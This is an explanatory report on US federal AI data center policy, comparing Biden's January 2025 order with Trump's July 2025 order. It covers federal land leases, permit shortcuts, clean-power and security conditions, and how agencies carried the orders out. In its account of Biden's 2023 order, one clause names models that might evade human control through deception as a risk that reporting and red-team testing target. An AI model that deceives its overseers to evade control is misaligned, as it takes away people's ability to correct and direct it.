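# Federal AI infrastructure policy from Biden to Trump: what continued, what changed, and why

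## Why the federal government became involved in AI data centers

Through its AI infrastructure policy, the United States government helps private companies build the data centers, power plants and power lines that artificial intelligence (AI) needs. The policy took shape in late 2024 under President Joe Biden and continued under President Donald Trump, who took office on January 20, 2025. The government offers federal land, faster permits and help with electricity, and it can attach conditions to that help. Biden's most far-reaching step was Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025 (the January 2025 order), in which he told agencies to lease land for very large AI data centers. Trump replaced it with Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025 (the July 2025 order), and continued to offer land. A year later, the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal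 Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) described officials turning over large tracts for data centers and their power plants, partly to overcome growing local opposition. The same week, the Department of Energy promised about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones from a single project in western Kentucky in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

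### Data centers and the power they need

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. An AI data center holds mostly specialized chips, which train AI models and run the finished models for users. Training is the long calculation that turns data into a working AI system. For the largest models, tens of thousands of chips share this calculation and constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to put them close together. This concentrates a very large demand for electricity at one point on the grid.

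Older data centers drew tens of megawatts, but by 2024 companies were planning campuses that would draw a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site that draws that much all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, about as much as 800,000 American homes.

Builders could put up data centers in about two years, but getting power to them could take much longer. Before a utility connects such a large load, it has to study whether its lines and substations can carry it, and it often has to build new ones. New power plants face a similar wait to connect. American electricity demand had barely grown since the mid-2000s, so neither utilities nor the manufacturers of transformers and turbines were ready for a jump. A gas plant also needs an air permit, a builder who fills wetlands usually needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and a long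 power line may need the consent of several states. A project that needs federal land or a major federal approval usually also triggers a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act.

Most data centers stand on private land, and utilities, states and local governments make most of the decisions about them. The federal government has leverage where it owns the land or issues the permit, and it owns more than a quarter of the country's land. It also had a security motive, which Biden explained in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, almost three months before the January 2025 order. He wrote that AI development "depends heavily on computational resources" and that the country had to keep building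 the most advanced computing facilities to maintain its lead. He therefore told the office of the White House chief of staff to coordinate faster permits and incentives for AI infrastructure, including power generation, transmission lines and fiber links.

### AGI and the idea of a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though there is no agreed test for it. The AGI-race belief combines two claims, that AGI may come soon and that the country that builds it first gains a decisive advantage. Defenders of the second claim usually point to a feedback loop in which AGI could do AI research, so the leader could improve its systems too fast for rivals to catch up and then convert its lead into military or economic power. People who accept both claims see a two-year wait for a grid connection as a national security problem.

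Someone who doesn't believe in a race to AGI can still want data centers in the United States for jobs, exports or ordinary military uses. Official language rarely separates the two positions. In NSM-25, Biden warned that the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), predicted that frontier AI would matter for security "in the near future". Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Both presidents plainly believed in a competition, but neither phrase implies a belief in AGI, so their talk of a race is, on its own, weak evidence that they believed in a race to AGI.

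### What an executive order can do

Both presidents made this policy largely by executive order, a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards, 2021), explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress delegated it. For example, a president can tell the Secretary of Energy to offer land under a leasing power that a statute already gives the department. The president cannot use an order to create that power, repeal NEPA or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and courts can set aside an agency's action under an order if it conflicts with a statute. Biden's AI orders also defined "agency" to exclude independent regulators such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees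 interstate power transmission.

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone revokes it. A later president can normally revoke it by signing another order, without consulting Congress or the courts, unless Congress has written its terms into law. Richards gives the example of a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement ten months later, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Presidential memoranda such as NSM-25 draw on the same powers.

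Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. After Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, he therefore had to tell officials separately to find the resulting rules and policies and reverse the ones they objected to.

### The two administrations on AI risk

Biden's main statement on the subject was *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on October 30. He wrote of AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and set out eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and others covered competition, workers, civil rights and privacy. Much of the order called for guidance and studies, but Biden also had the Commerce Department require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". He did this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. Dual-use foundation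 models are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to bring out dangerous behavior.

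Until the department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold for a model. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer. Biden thus placed the largest data centers under safety oversight more than a year before he offered land for building them.

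Biden issued NSM-25 because the 2023 order required it. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that the memorandum is nearly 40 pages long and covers a great deal. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested before release. He also insisted that the United States stay ahead, and Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, called American leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security. The memorandum combined caution about the technology with eagerness to build it. Biden evidently saw no conflict between the two, because he argued that the United States had to lead if AI was to be safe.

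Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). According to a White House count that March, the order rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days after taking office, he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on AI. His stated concern about AI systems was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the word "safe" appears only once in the order, in the title of Executive Order 14110.

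Even so, Trump did not immediately rescind all of Biden's AI directives. He left the January 2025 order, which was six days old on inauguration day, in place until July, and he did not rescind NSM-25 until June 2026, through NSPM-11. The delays do not necessarily mean that he approved of these documents, since a new administration has many to review. But the idea that NSM-25 was simply overlooked is not very convincing, because it carried out a directive in Executive Order 14110 and so fell squarely within the review Trump ordered in January 2025.

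By then the two positions had moved slightly closer. In the White House memorandum, Trump still complained that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", but he also required military and intelligence AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and asked for standard methods of testing it. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets that memorandum and an executive order of June 2 as a turn toward caution after a period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions. There was little sign of this caution in January 2025, when the infrastructure policy passed from Biden to Trump.

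### The two administrations on climate

The Biden and Trump administrations differed more clearly on climate. In NSM-25, Biden called for faster permits but said the effort had to be consistent with the country's goals for managing climate risks. He went further in the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), where he wanted new AI infrastructure "matched with new, clean electricity generation resources".

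Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked twelve Biden orders, most of them on climate or the environment, in the White House's *Executive Order 14154* (2025). In the same order, he disbanded the working group that estimated the social cost of greenhouse gases, the damage in dollars from each additional ton, and told agencies to put "efficiency and certainty" ahead of other aims when they issue permits. He also began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement through the White House's *Executive Order 14162* (2025). The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Prioritizes Fossil Fuel Development and Rolls Back Climate Action* describes that day's energy orders as an effort to speed fossil fuel development, reverse federal climate action and keep wind farms off federal lands and waters.

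The most important order for data centers is the White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025), in which Trump declared a national energy emergency. He blamed part of the coming shortage on demand from "the next generation of technology", without naming AI, and told agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects, including on federal land. His definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and moving water, but omits wind and sunlight. Biden's definition of clean energy a week earlier had included both, and had included fossil fuel plants only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Both definitions include nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power.

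Biden and Trump agreed that the country needed more power plants quickly, though they disagreed strongly about which kinds to build and what to do about their emissions. Trump renewed the national energy emergency a year after declaring it, in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026).

### Timeline

- **September 12, 2024:** White House officials meet technology and power company executives to discuss AI data centers.
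- **October 24, 2024:** Biden issues NSM-25.
- **November 5, 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election.
- **January 14, 2025:** Biden signs the January 2025 order.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump takes office, revokes Executive Order 14110 and declares an energy emergency.
- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on AI dominance.
- **April 3, 2025:** The Department of Energy names 16 of its sites as candidates for data centers.
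- **June 3, 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **July 23, 2025:** Trump releases his AI action plan, revokes the January 2025 order and signs the July 2025 order.
- **July 24, 2025:** The Department of Energy selects four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.
- **January 12, 2026:** Trump extends the energy emergency.
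- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs an executive order on AI security.
- **Early June 2026:** Trump issues NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25.
- **July 29, 2026:** The Department of Energy announces its partnership in western Kentucky.
- **Early September 2026:** A plan for the government's own advanced AI computing facilities falls due under NSPM-11.
- **Early October 2026:** The deadline passes for agencies to form partnerships with companies on securing AI technology and data centers, also under NSPM-11.

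### The puzzle

Trump came to office opposed to Biden on AI risk and climate, the two subjects that bear most directly on AI data centers. On his first day, he revoked Biden's AI safety order and main climate orders. But he left Biden's order on building data centers on federal land in place for six months, and after revoking it, his administration pursued much of the same policy.

Federal involvement in AI data centers has three possible explanations. Officials in both administrations may have held the AGI-race belief, which would make data centers urgent whatever else they disagreed about. The cause may also be institutional momentum, the tendency of a policy to continue because staff, legal powers, budgets and plans for it already exist. Or the companies may have wanted land, permits and power, and pressed whichever administration was in office. All three explanations can be partly true,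 which makes them hard to tell apart. For example, an Energy Department official who reuses a list of sites that colleagues compiled under Biden may do so because the list already exists, because a developer has asked about one of the sites, or because she thinks China is close behind.

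## How Biden's January 2025 order was meant to work

In January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave agencies just under three years to turn federal land into working data centers. The departments of Defense and Energy were to name sites by the end of February 2025, open bidding by the end of March, and choose companies by the end of June. The companies were to start building by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

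In his signing statement, part of the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership*, Biden promised that the country would not be "out-built" in AI and would not give up clean air and water to stay ahead. In her own White House statement, Vice President Kamala Harris recalled the vision of AI in the public interest she had presented at the first global summit on AI safety, and argued that it could come true only if the United States remained the leader.

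Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy at the White House, gave a more practical reason. *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly* (Parvini, 2025) reports that he expected leading developers to want training sites of up to five gigawatts by around 2028. Officials worried that companies would build abroad if they couldn't find that much power at home. Scientific American's *Biden Opens Publicly Owned Land to Data Centers Run on Clean Energy* cites a POLITICO report that Biden pushed for the order partly because companies were considering subsidies in the Middle East.

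### Finding the sites

The two departments had 45 days, until February 28, to identify at least three sites each, "if possible". Each site had to suit a frontier AI data center, which Biden defined as one able to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. The definition includes no figure for size or power, though White House staff wrote of "gigawatt-scale" data centers in the accompanying fact sheet. The standard would rise as models improved, so a cluster that qualified in 2025 might no longer qualify when it opened in 2027.

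Biden listed ten features that agencies should look for in a site. Some were what any developer would want, such as level, stable ground and a nearby high-voltage line with spare capacity. Others were meant to protect people living nearby, such as a preference for areas that did not persistently fail federal air quality standards and where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average. Agencies were also to favor sites near communities that wanted a data center and avoid streams and wetlands covered by federal water law. Building on dry ground in areas with clean air usually requires fewer permits, so several of these preferences served the goal of building quickly as well as protecting health.

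The Interior Department had until March 15 to find land for the power plants. Its Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, would give priority to places with clean energy projects already planned and approved for connection to the grid. It would also look for land near transmission lines with at least a gigawatt of spare capacity. Each department then had to decide whether it had the legal authority to lease or grant access to the land it had picked. Defense and Energy could offer a site to bidders only after confirming that authority.

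### Bids, winners and owners

The Defense and Energy departments had until March 31 to invite proposals, and bidding would close within 30 days. In that month a company had to choose a site and explain how it would finance, build and dismantle the project. It also had to describe the AI training it planned to do there, its labor standards and its security measures. A month is very short for a project costing billions of dollars, so the deadline favored companies that already had plans.

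Biden listed sixteen factors for the secretaries to consider when comparing bids, including the project's financing, the skill of the technical staff, energy and water efficiency, the effect on local electricity prices, and experience with similar construction. He didn't assign weights to them, so the secretaries could have decided how much a generous labor agreement should count against, for example, a stronger record of building on time.

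Several provisions aimed to keep the largest companies from winning all the sites. The secretaries had to consult the Attorney General about competition and consider whether a bidder already had a federal site. They also had to select at least one group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied and the secretaries judged the choice to be in the public interest. Parvini reported that officials described some of the sites as reserved for smaller AI companies, but under those conditions the order did not guarantee them any.

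The winning bidders, due to be chosen by June 30, could then apply for a lease and the federal permits their projects needed. The government would keep ownership of the land and charge fair market value for its use, while the companies would own the data centers and power plants. A data center's owner did not have to operate it, so a property developer could build one for an AI company to run. Tenants would also own what they created on the site, including their AI models.

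### The lease terms

Defense and Energy had to write ten terms into the leases. The first set target dates for construction and operation, which depended on the company getting its permits. The table groups the other nine by purpose.

| Purpose | What the tenant had to do |
|---|---|
| Clean power | Procure enough new clean generation for the data center's planned needs, deliverable to the site and matched to its use hour by hour. Explore options such as geothermal power, long-duration storage and carbon capture. |
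| Cost | Pay for construction, power supply, transmission lines, federal environmental reviews, eventual dismantling and the use of the land. |
| Security of model weights | Follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security for everything on the site, including model weights. |
| Control over investors | Report sources of capital, and limit the role of anyone whom Defense or Energy considered a security concern. |
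| Testing | Sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on joint research and evaluation of models for serious risks. |
| Government access | Take part in regular assessments of what the models mean for national security, and offer them to the government for security uses on terms no worse than market rates. |
| Compute for small firms | Plan to offer startups and small firms the computing capacity not dedicated to frontier training, on nondiscriminatory terms. |
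| US-made chips | Buy an "appropriate" share of advanced chips made in the United States as far as practicable, or plan to qualify such chips for later use. |

The ten terms do not include labor standards. The White House fact sheet listed prevailing wages and good labor relations among tenants' obligations, but the order lists them among the sixteen criteria for judging bids. Those criteria also include project labor agreements, contracts in which a builder and unions settle the conditions for a whole project before hiring begins. Parvini reported that construction on the sites would have to use such agreements, but under the order they only improved a bidder's chances.

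The clean power term required new plants because if a data center bought power from an existing wind farm, the farm's previous customers might have to turn to gas or coal, which would raise total emissions. Biden also required hourly matching, meaning that clean power generated in each hour must cover the data center's use in that hour. A tenant therefore could not offset its use at night with surplus solar power from the afternoon. The cost term was meant to keep utilities from charging all their customers for lines built for a data center.

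The security terms were meant to prevent the theft of advanced models, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the finished model without paying to train it. Biden told AISI to identify the standards that tenants must follow, and he gave the Defense Department a year to write regulations, with penalties, for protecting computing hardware on its sites. The Energy Department was to impose nearly the same rules on its own land, as far as the law allowed.

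Testing with AISI was voluntary for companies under NSM-25, but on federal land it would have become a condition of the lease. The condition was fairly mild, because Biden set no standard that a model had to meet and gave AISI no power to block the release of a model that did badly.

The secretaries had to impose all ten terms only to the extent consistent with their legal authority and with national defense, national security or the public interest. A secretary who believed that the clean power rule would slow the country down could have cited that clause to weaken the rule without a new order from the president.

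### Power lines, geothermal heat and reactors

Companies that leased federal sites could still wait years for electricity, so Biden gave the Energy Department 60 days to set up a system for grid operators to report where they had spare capacity. The reports were to focus on connections that existing power plants did not fully use and on fossil fuel plants that could give up part of their connection to a clean plant. They were also to cover clean projects that had permission to connect but were still unbuilt. Within 120 days, the department was to produce a ranked list of underused connection points relevant to the federal sites.

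The Energy Department had until September 30 to start using its existing powers to plan, finance or build transmission lines where the grid needed them. One option was to work through the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that owns transmission lines in the West. Biden also asked the Energy Secretary to consider designating national interest electric transmission corridors around the sites, where federal regulators can sometimes approve a line that a state has refused. To ease the equipment shortage, the department could buy transformers and resell them, to give manufacturers enough certain demand to expand. But the order came with no new money and was subject to available appropriations.

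Geothermal plants use underground heat and can run day and night, which suits a data center's steady demand. Biden asked the Interior Department to designate at least five "Priority Geothermal Zones" by March 15, again "if possible". The department was to give projects there the fastest permits, set a national target for geothermal capacity, and begin a general environmental review of geothermal plants within 60 days. It also had 180 days to create a program with dedicated staff to speed up certain kinds of geothermal leasing, including on land already under an oil and gas lease or a mining claim.

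Biden's order also included longer-term plans for nuclear power. Within 180 days, the Departments of Defense and Energy were to publish a joint list of ten sites, or as many as they could find, where new reactors could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035. Within a year, they were to publish plans covering reactor types, licensing, uranium transport and spent fuel storage. Since the data centers were to open eight years before the 2035 target, their first electricity would have to come from other sources.

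### Whether the schedule was realistic

The beginning and end of the schedule look achievable. Agencies can compile a list of sites from land records they already hold, and two years is about how long it takes to build a data center. The six months between the choice of winners and the start of construction look much less achievable, because a company would have had to negotiate a lease and obtain every construction permit in that time. In its 2023 amendments to NEPA, Congress allowed agencies two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment.

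Biden tried to save time by having part of the environmental review done early. The Defense Department would first review the environmental effects of AI data centers in general, and the reviews of particular sites could then reuse its findings. But that general review was due when bidding closed, by the end of April 2025 at the latest, so the department had at most three and a half months after he signed the order. Agencies would also apply categorical exclusions, which exempt a class of federal actions from detailed review under NEPA, and propose new ones within 120 days. Developers could seek help under FAST-41, a 2015 program that coordinates permits for large projects and publishes their schedules. Biden set a goal of issuing construction permits by the end of 2025, or as soon afterward as the law allowed.

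Clean power was probably the tightest constraint. Reactors would come too late, and new geothermal fields and long transmission lines also take years. That left mainly solar, wind and batteries, along with projects already in development. Biden repeatedly directed agencies toward clean power projects that had permission to connect to the grid but had not yet started construction, because these were the most likely source of new power by 2027.

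The handover made all of this harder. The earliest deadline fell 39 days after Trump's inauguration, so the next administration was left to carry out every step with a deadline. The Senate confirmed Trump's Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, on February 3, leaving him 25 days to identify the first sites. Axios' *White House unveils AI data center executive order* (2025) noted that much of the order depended on studies and agency actions still to come under Trump.

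The law firm Foley & Lardner was blunter in *Biden's AI Infrastructure Executive Order Is Too Late* (2025). It admired the order's detail, which it likened to legislation, but thought the work was "likely all for naught" because Trump's cabinet would ignore the order even if Trump did not revoke it. The drafting shows some haste. The order gives two different dates for Executive Order 14110, and its cost term cites the wrong subsection for the clean power rule.

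Joseph Majkut, who directed the energy security and climate program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggested in S&P Global's *Biden executive order seeks to boost AI data centers, clean power* (2025) that federal land could appeal to the next administration as an alternative for developers who found permits too difficult to get elsewhere. He expected the order's conditions to change, especially those on energy.

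### Critics and defenders of the conditions

Critics attacked the order from opposite sides, and Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* makes both cases. One is that the order asked too much of bidders, who had to show that they could train advanced models, save energy and water, and keep the site secure. Large technology companies could afford to meet these conditions much more easily than small ones, so the order might weaken the competition that Biden wanted to encourage. The added burden might also deter investors altogether.

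The first point is persuasive. Biden offered small organizations technical help with their bids and wanted at least one award to go to them, but a group of startups would still have had to finance a data center and its power supply. The second point is overstated, because the lease terms applied only to companies that chose a federal site. A developer who disliked them could build on private land, as most did anyway. The main risk was that the sites would attract few bidders, because the land, permits and grid access on offer had to make up for ten lease terms.

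Trump's White House later made a harsher version of the complaint. In a July 2025 fact sheet quoted by the National Law Review, it said the order loaded data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The climate charge is fair, since clean power was a central condition. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) counted a dozen uses of the phrase "clean power". The DEI charge has little support in the text. The order uses "diversity" to describe geology, "equity" in a standard legal disclaimer and "inclusion" in reference to suitable terrain. The nearest provisions concern labor standards, consultation with tribes and the health of nearby communities.

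On the other side, environmental groups had warned the administration before the signing not to loosen the rules. *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order* argues that the end-of-2025 permit deadline prioritized winning the AI race over careful scrutiny, and that categorical exclusions could let harmful projects through. It also says geothermal drilling, which increasingly uses fracking techniques, could strain water supplies and cause earthquakes. *This Late-Breaking Biden Executive Order Could Further Empower the AI Oligarchy*, in the left-wing magazine Mother Jones, credits Biden for making developers build their own climate-friendly power supply but objects to handing public land to AI companies.

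Biden gave the Energy Department 60 days to publish draft reporting requirements that included data centers' water use. J. Alan Roberson, who led an association of state drinking water officials, overlooked this when he told Parvini that Biden could have had agencies collect information on how much water data centers use but had not done so. Biden also called for voluntary industry targets on water and energy efficiency. For federal sites, the goal was to keep total electricity use below 1.1 times what the computers themselves consume.

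The defenders thought that building so fast required the conditions. In Environment America's *Biden issues executive order to fast-track data centers for AI* (2025), Johanna Neumann of that group's research center called them a safeguard against "a race to the bottom" for the environment and health. In the same statement, Abe Scarr of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund defended the cost term, saying other customers should not have to pay for grid upgrades that data centers make necessary. Both urged Trump to keep the protections. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, had warned Biden a month earlier against rushing data centers. He praised the order for recognizing the risks to the grid and the climate but doubted that Trump would carry it out.

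Industry groups mostly welcomed the order. Chip Pickering, chief executive of the trade association INCOMPAS (2025), said that the country could not win in AI without new energy supplies and data infrastructure. Praise on the day of signing did not commit companies to anything, though, and bids would have been a much better test of whether they could accept the terms.

### What agencies did before the revocation

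Trump at first seemed ready to keep the order. When a reporter asked on January 21 whether he would rescind it, he replied "no, I wouldn't do that", according to Government Technology's *Trump Announces Billion-Dollar Strategic AI Investment* (2025). Shivaram (2025) reported that week in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* that Trump also wanted to see federal land "opened up for data centers". Electricity demand from data centers had already been a top topic between Biden and Trump officials, outgoing Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk said in an E&E News story reprinted by Scientific American (2025).

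Trump did not revoke the order until July 23, so it was still in force when the February, March and June deadlines passed. The deadline for the 180-day tasks also passed ten days before he revoked it.

Neither department publicly named its sites by February 28. They may still have met the deadline, because Biden required them to identify sites by then but to announce them only when bidding opened. The Air Force had been studying possible locations since early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The January order that gave the Defense Secretary such a task was Biden's, though the magazine attributes the work to one that Trump issued that month.

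The first public sign from the Defense Department came on March 24, when the Air Force asked companies whether they would lease up to 620 acres at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Tucson, Arizona, for a commercial data center of 500 megawatts or more. Its notice, *Commercial Data Center RFI* (2025), cited three of Trump's orders and none of Biden's. The Air Force was also open to gas-fired generation on the site and did not require carbon capture. The notice covered one site, whereas Biden had asked for three, and its 500-megawatt minimum was half the gigawatt scale in his fact sheet.

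The Energy Department published a list of 16 candidate sites, well above the required number, on April 3, almost five weeks after the February 28 deadline. Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) traces the idea to Biden's order, and the department kept his goal of starting operations by the end of 2027. Neither department had published a list by February 28, though either may have had an internal one.

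The departments more clearly missed the next two deadlines. Both asked for information in the spring, but neither invited bids by March 31, and the Air Force stated in its notice that it was not offering a lease. In late May, Trump was still asking the Energy Department to designate a first site within 90 days, according to ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025). In late July, the department expected to invite bids in the coming months and perhaps choose partners by the end of the year, ExecutiveGov reported. The Air Force first offered land in October, on five bases, which Breaking Defense called the Defense Department's first concrete step under Trump's July order.

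Agencies could have carried out some of the order's other tasks without the public knowing. For example, the studies of electricity prices and supply chain risks were to go to the president, and Biden did not require anyone to publish them. The Defense and Energy departments had not chosen any winning bidders for leases under the order when Trump revoked it, so no company had been bound by its terms.

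## What Trump's July 2025 order kept and removed

Trump signed the July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day he released his AI action plan. It is four pages long in the Federal Register, compared with 21 for Biden's order. Trump left out the timetable for choosing sites, the bidding rules and the lease terms, which account for much of the difference. He kept the offer of federal land and most of the permit measures and opened them to many more projects.

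The order directs federal agencies, as far as the law and their budgets allow. The action plan, by contrast, contains recommendations that agencies need not follow, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*.

### Which projects qualify

Trump reserved most of the help for Qualifying Projects, which come in two kinds. A "Data Center Project" needs more than 100 megawatts of new electric load for training AI models, running them, simulation or producing synthetic training data. A "Covered Component Project" builds or manufactures something that such a data center depends on, for example a power line, a gas pipeline, a turbine or computer chips. A project of either kind qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

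- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Every data center project passes the second test automatically, because a facility must need more than 100 megawatts to count as a Data Center Project. The other three tests matter mainly for the supply chain. A transformer factory that uses little power could still qualify because its owner is spending $500 million or because a secretary designates it. Trump set no criteria for the national security test and did not say who applies it, so a sponsor could argue that almost any large supplier to AI data centers meets it.

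Read strictly, the order excludes a 60-megawatt AI data center even if a secretary wants to designate it. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), describes the designation power more loosely, as covering "other data center or related infrastructure projects" that the four secretaries select. The order's threshold is a tenth of the gigawatt scale Biden's staff had in mind.

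### Federal money and the 50 percent presumption

Trump told the Commerce Secretary to launch an initiative to provide financial support for Qualifying Projects. It could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer agrees in advance to purchase what a project will produce. These agreements make it easier for a project to borrow because lenders can see where its revenue will come from. The order gave the initiative no budget or deadline, and a president can't create a tax break by executive order, so Trump also asked agencies to report which of their existing programs could help.

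Federal money can bring a private project under NEPA, because the law applies to "major Federal actions" and funding may count as one. In 2023, Congress amended the law to exclude financial assistance when an agency has too little control over its use, but it set no percentage threshold. Trump's order added one by having agencies presume that they lack substantial control when federal aid covers less than half of a project's total cost. A $900 million federal loan for a $2 billion data center would cover 45 percent of the cost, so the loan alone would normally not trigger a review.

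An opponent could try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the loan contract let the agency approve the design. The presumption also covers only financial assistance, so a developer who leases federal land or needs a federal wetlands permit may still face a NEPA review because of the lease or permit.

### The infrastructure part of the AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers devoted the second of three parts of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived online by AGORA) to infrastructure. On permits, they mostly repeated the order, recommending new categorical exclusions, wider use of FAST-41, lighter environmental regulations and data centers on federal land. They also wanted more agencies to use PermitAI, an Energy Department project that applies AI to environmental reviews.

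The Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits, which approve classes of minor work in wetlands and streams in advance. In the order, Trump told the Corps to consider whether Qualifying Projects needed a nationwide permit of their own. His advisers went further, specifying that any such permit should cover sites the size of a modern AI data center and not require the builder to notify the Corps before starting.

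Much of the rest concerns the electric grid. The advisers wanted to prevent early closures of power plants, use backup generators during peak demand, get more capacity out of existing lines and find ways for large users to cut back when supply is short. They favored new supply from dispatchable plants, which operators can turn on when needed, along with advanced geothermal, fission and fusion.

America's AI Action Plan also proposed keeping equipment from foreign adversaries out of AI infrastructure and removing "extraneous policy requirements" from federal support for chip factories. Military and intelligence agencies would get data centers built to new technical standards and able to withstand the most capable state attackers. The Labor Department would expand apprenticeships to ease the shortage of electricians and cooling technicians. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a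 center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI security threats.

### The two orders compared

The table compares Biden's and Trump's orders on ten instruments. "Widened" means Trump offered the same kind of help to more projects or on easier terms.

| Instrument | January 2025 order | July 2025 order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Defense and Energy seek at least three sites each for frontier AI data centers, by fixed dates. | Defense, Energy and Interior offer land, with no minimum number and no dates. | Widened |
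| Categorical exclusions | Agencies adopt or propose exclusions for federal sites within 120 days. | Agencies list useful exclusions within 10 days and create new ones for projects on any land. | Widened |
| FAST-41 | The Permitting Council helps coordinate permits on federal sites. | The council may take on Qualifying Projects anywhere. | Widened |
| Endangered-species consultation | Agencies consult on each chosen site and try to finish within 90 days. | Agencies consult once on common construction work for the next ten years. | Widened |
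| Army Corps nationwide permits | The Corps lists useful permits within 180 days, then adds new ones as appropriate. | The Corps decides within 180 days whether a new permit is needed. | Kept |
| Finance | Agencies check whether their loan programs could help federal sites. | Commerce organizes loans, grants and other aid for Qualifying Projects. | Widened |
| Power source | Tenants procure new clean power that matches their use hour by hour. | No requirement. Coal and gas equipment can qualify for help. | Dropped |
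| Labor | Wages, apprenticeships and union agreements count when agencies compare bids. | No provision. | Dropped |
| Security | Leases set rules on cyber, physical and supply-chain security and on investors. | General clauses protect military bases and national security. | Narrowed |
| Model testing | Tenants sign a testing agreement with AISI. | No provision. | Dropped |

In January, Biden had already ordered federal coordination, alignment with defense, and data centers built together with their energy supply. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a trade press article, calls the July order and the plan a "radical shift" toward all three. The conditions on tenants did change radically, but much of the permit policy has a direct precedent in Biden's order.

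The two orders are most alike in the Army Corps review. Biden gave the Corps 180 days to work out which nationwide permits could help people build AI data centers, on federal land or elsewhere. That deadline passed on July 13, ten days before Trump gave the Corps another 180 days to answer nearly the same question.

Categorical exclusions also carried over. Both presidents relied on a 2023 amendment to NEPA that lets one agency adopt an exclusion another has established. Biden had agencies consider public comments before they settled on new exclusions, while Trump let them use "any sufficient basis" they chose and gave them 10 days for the first step.

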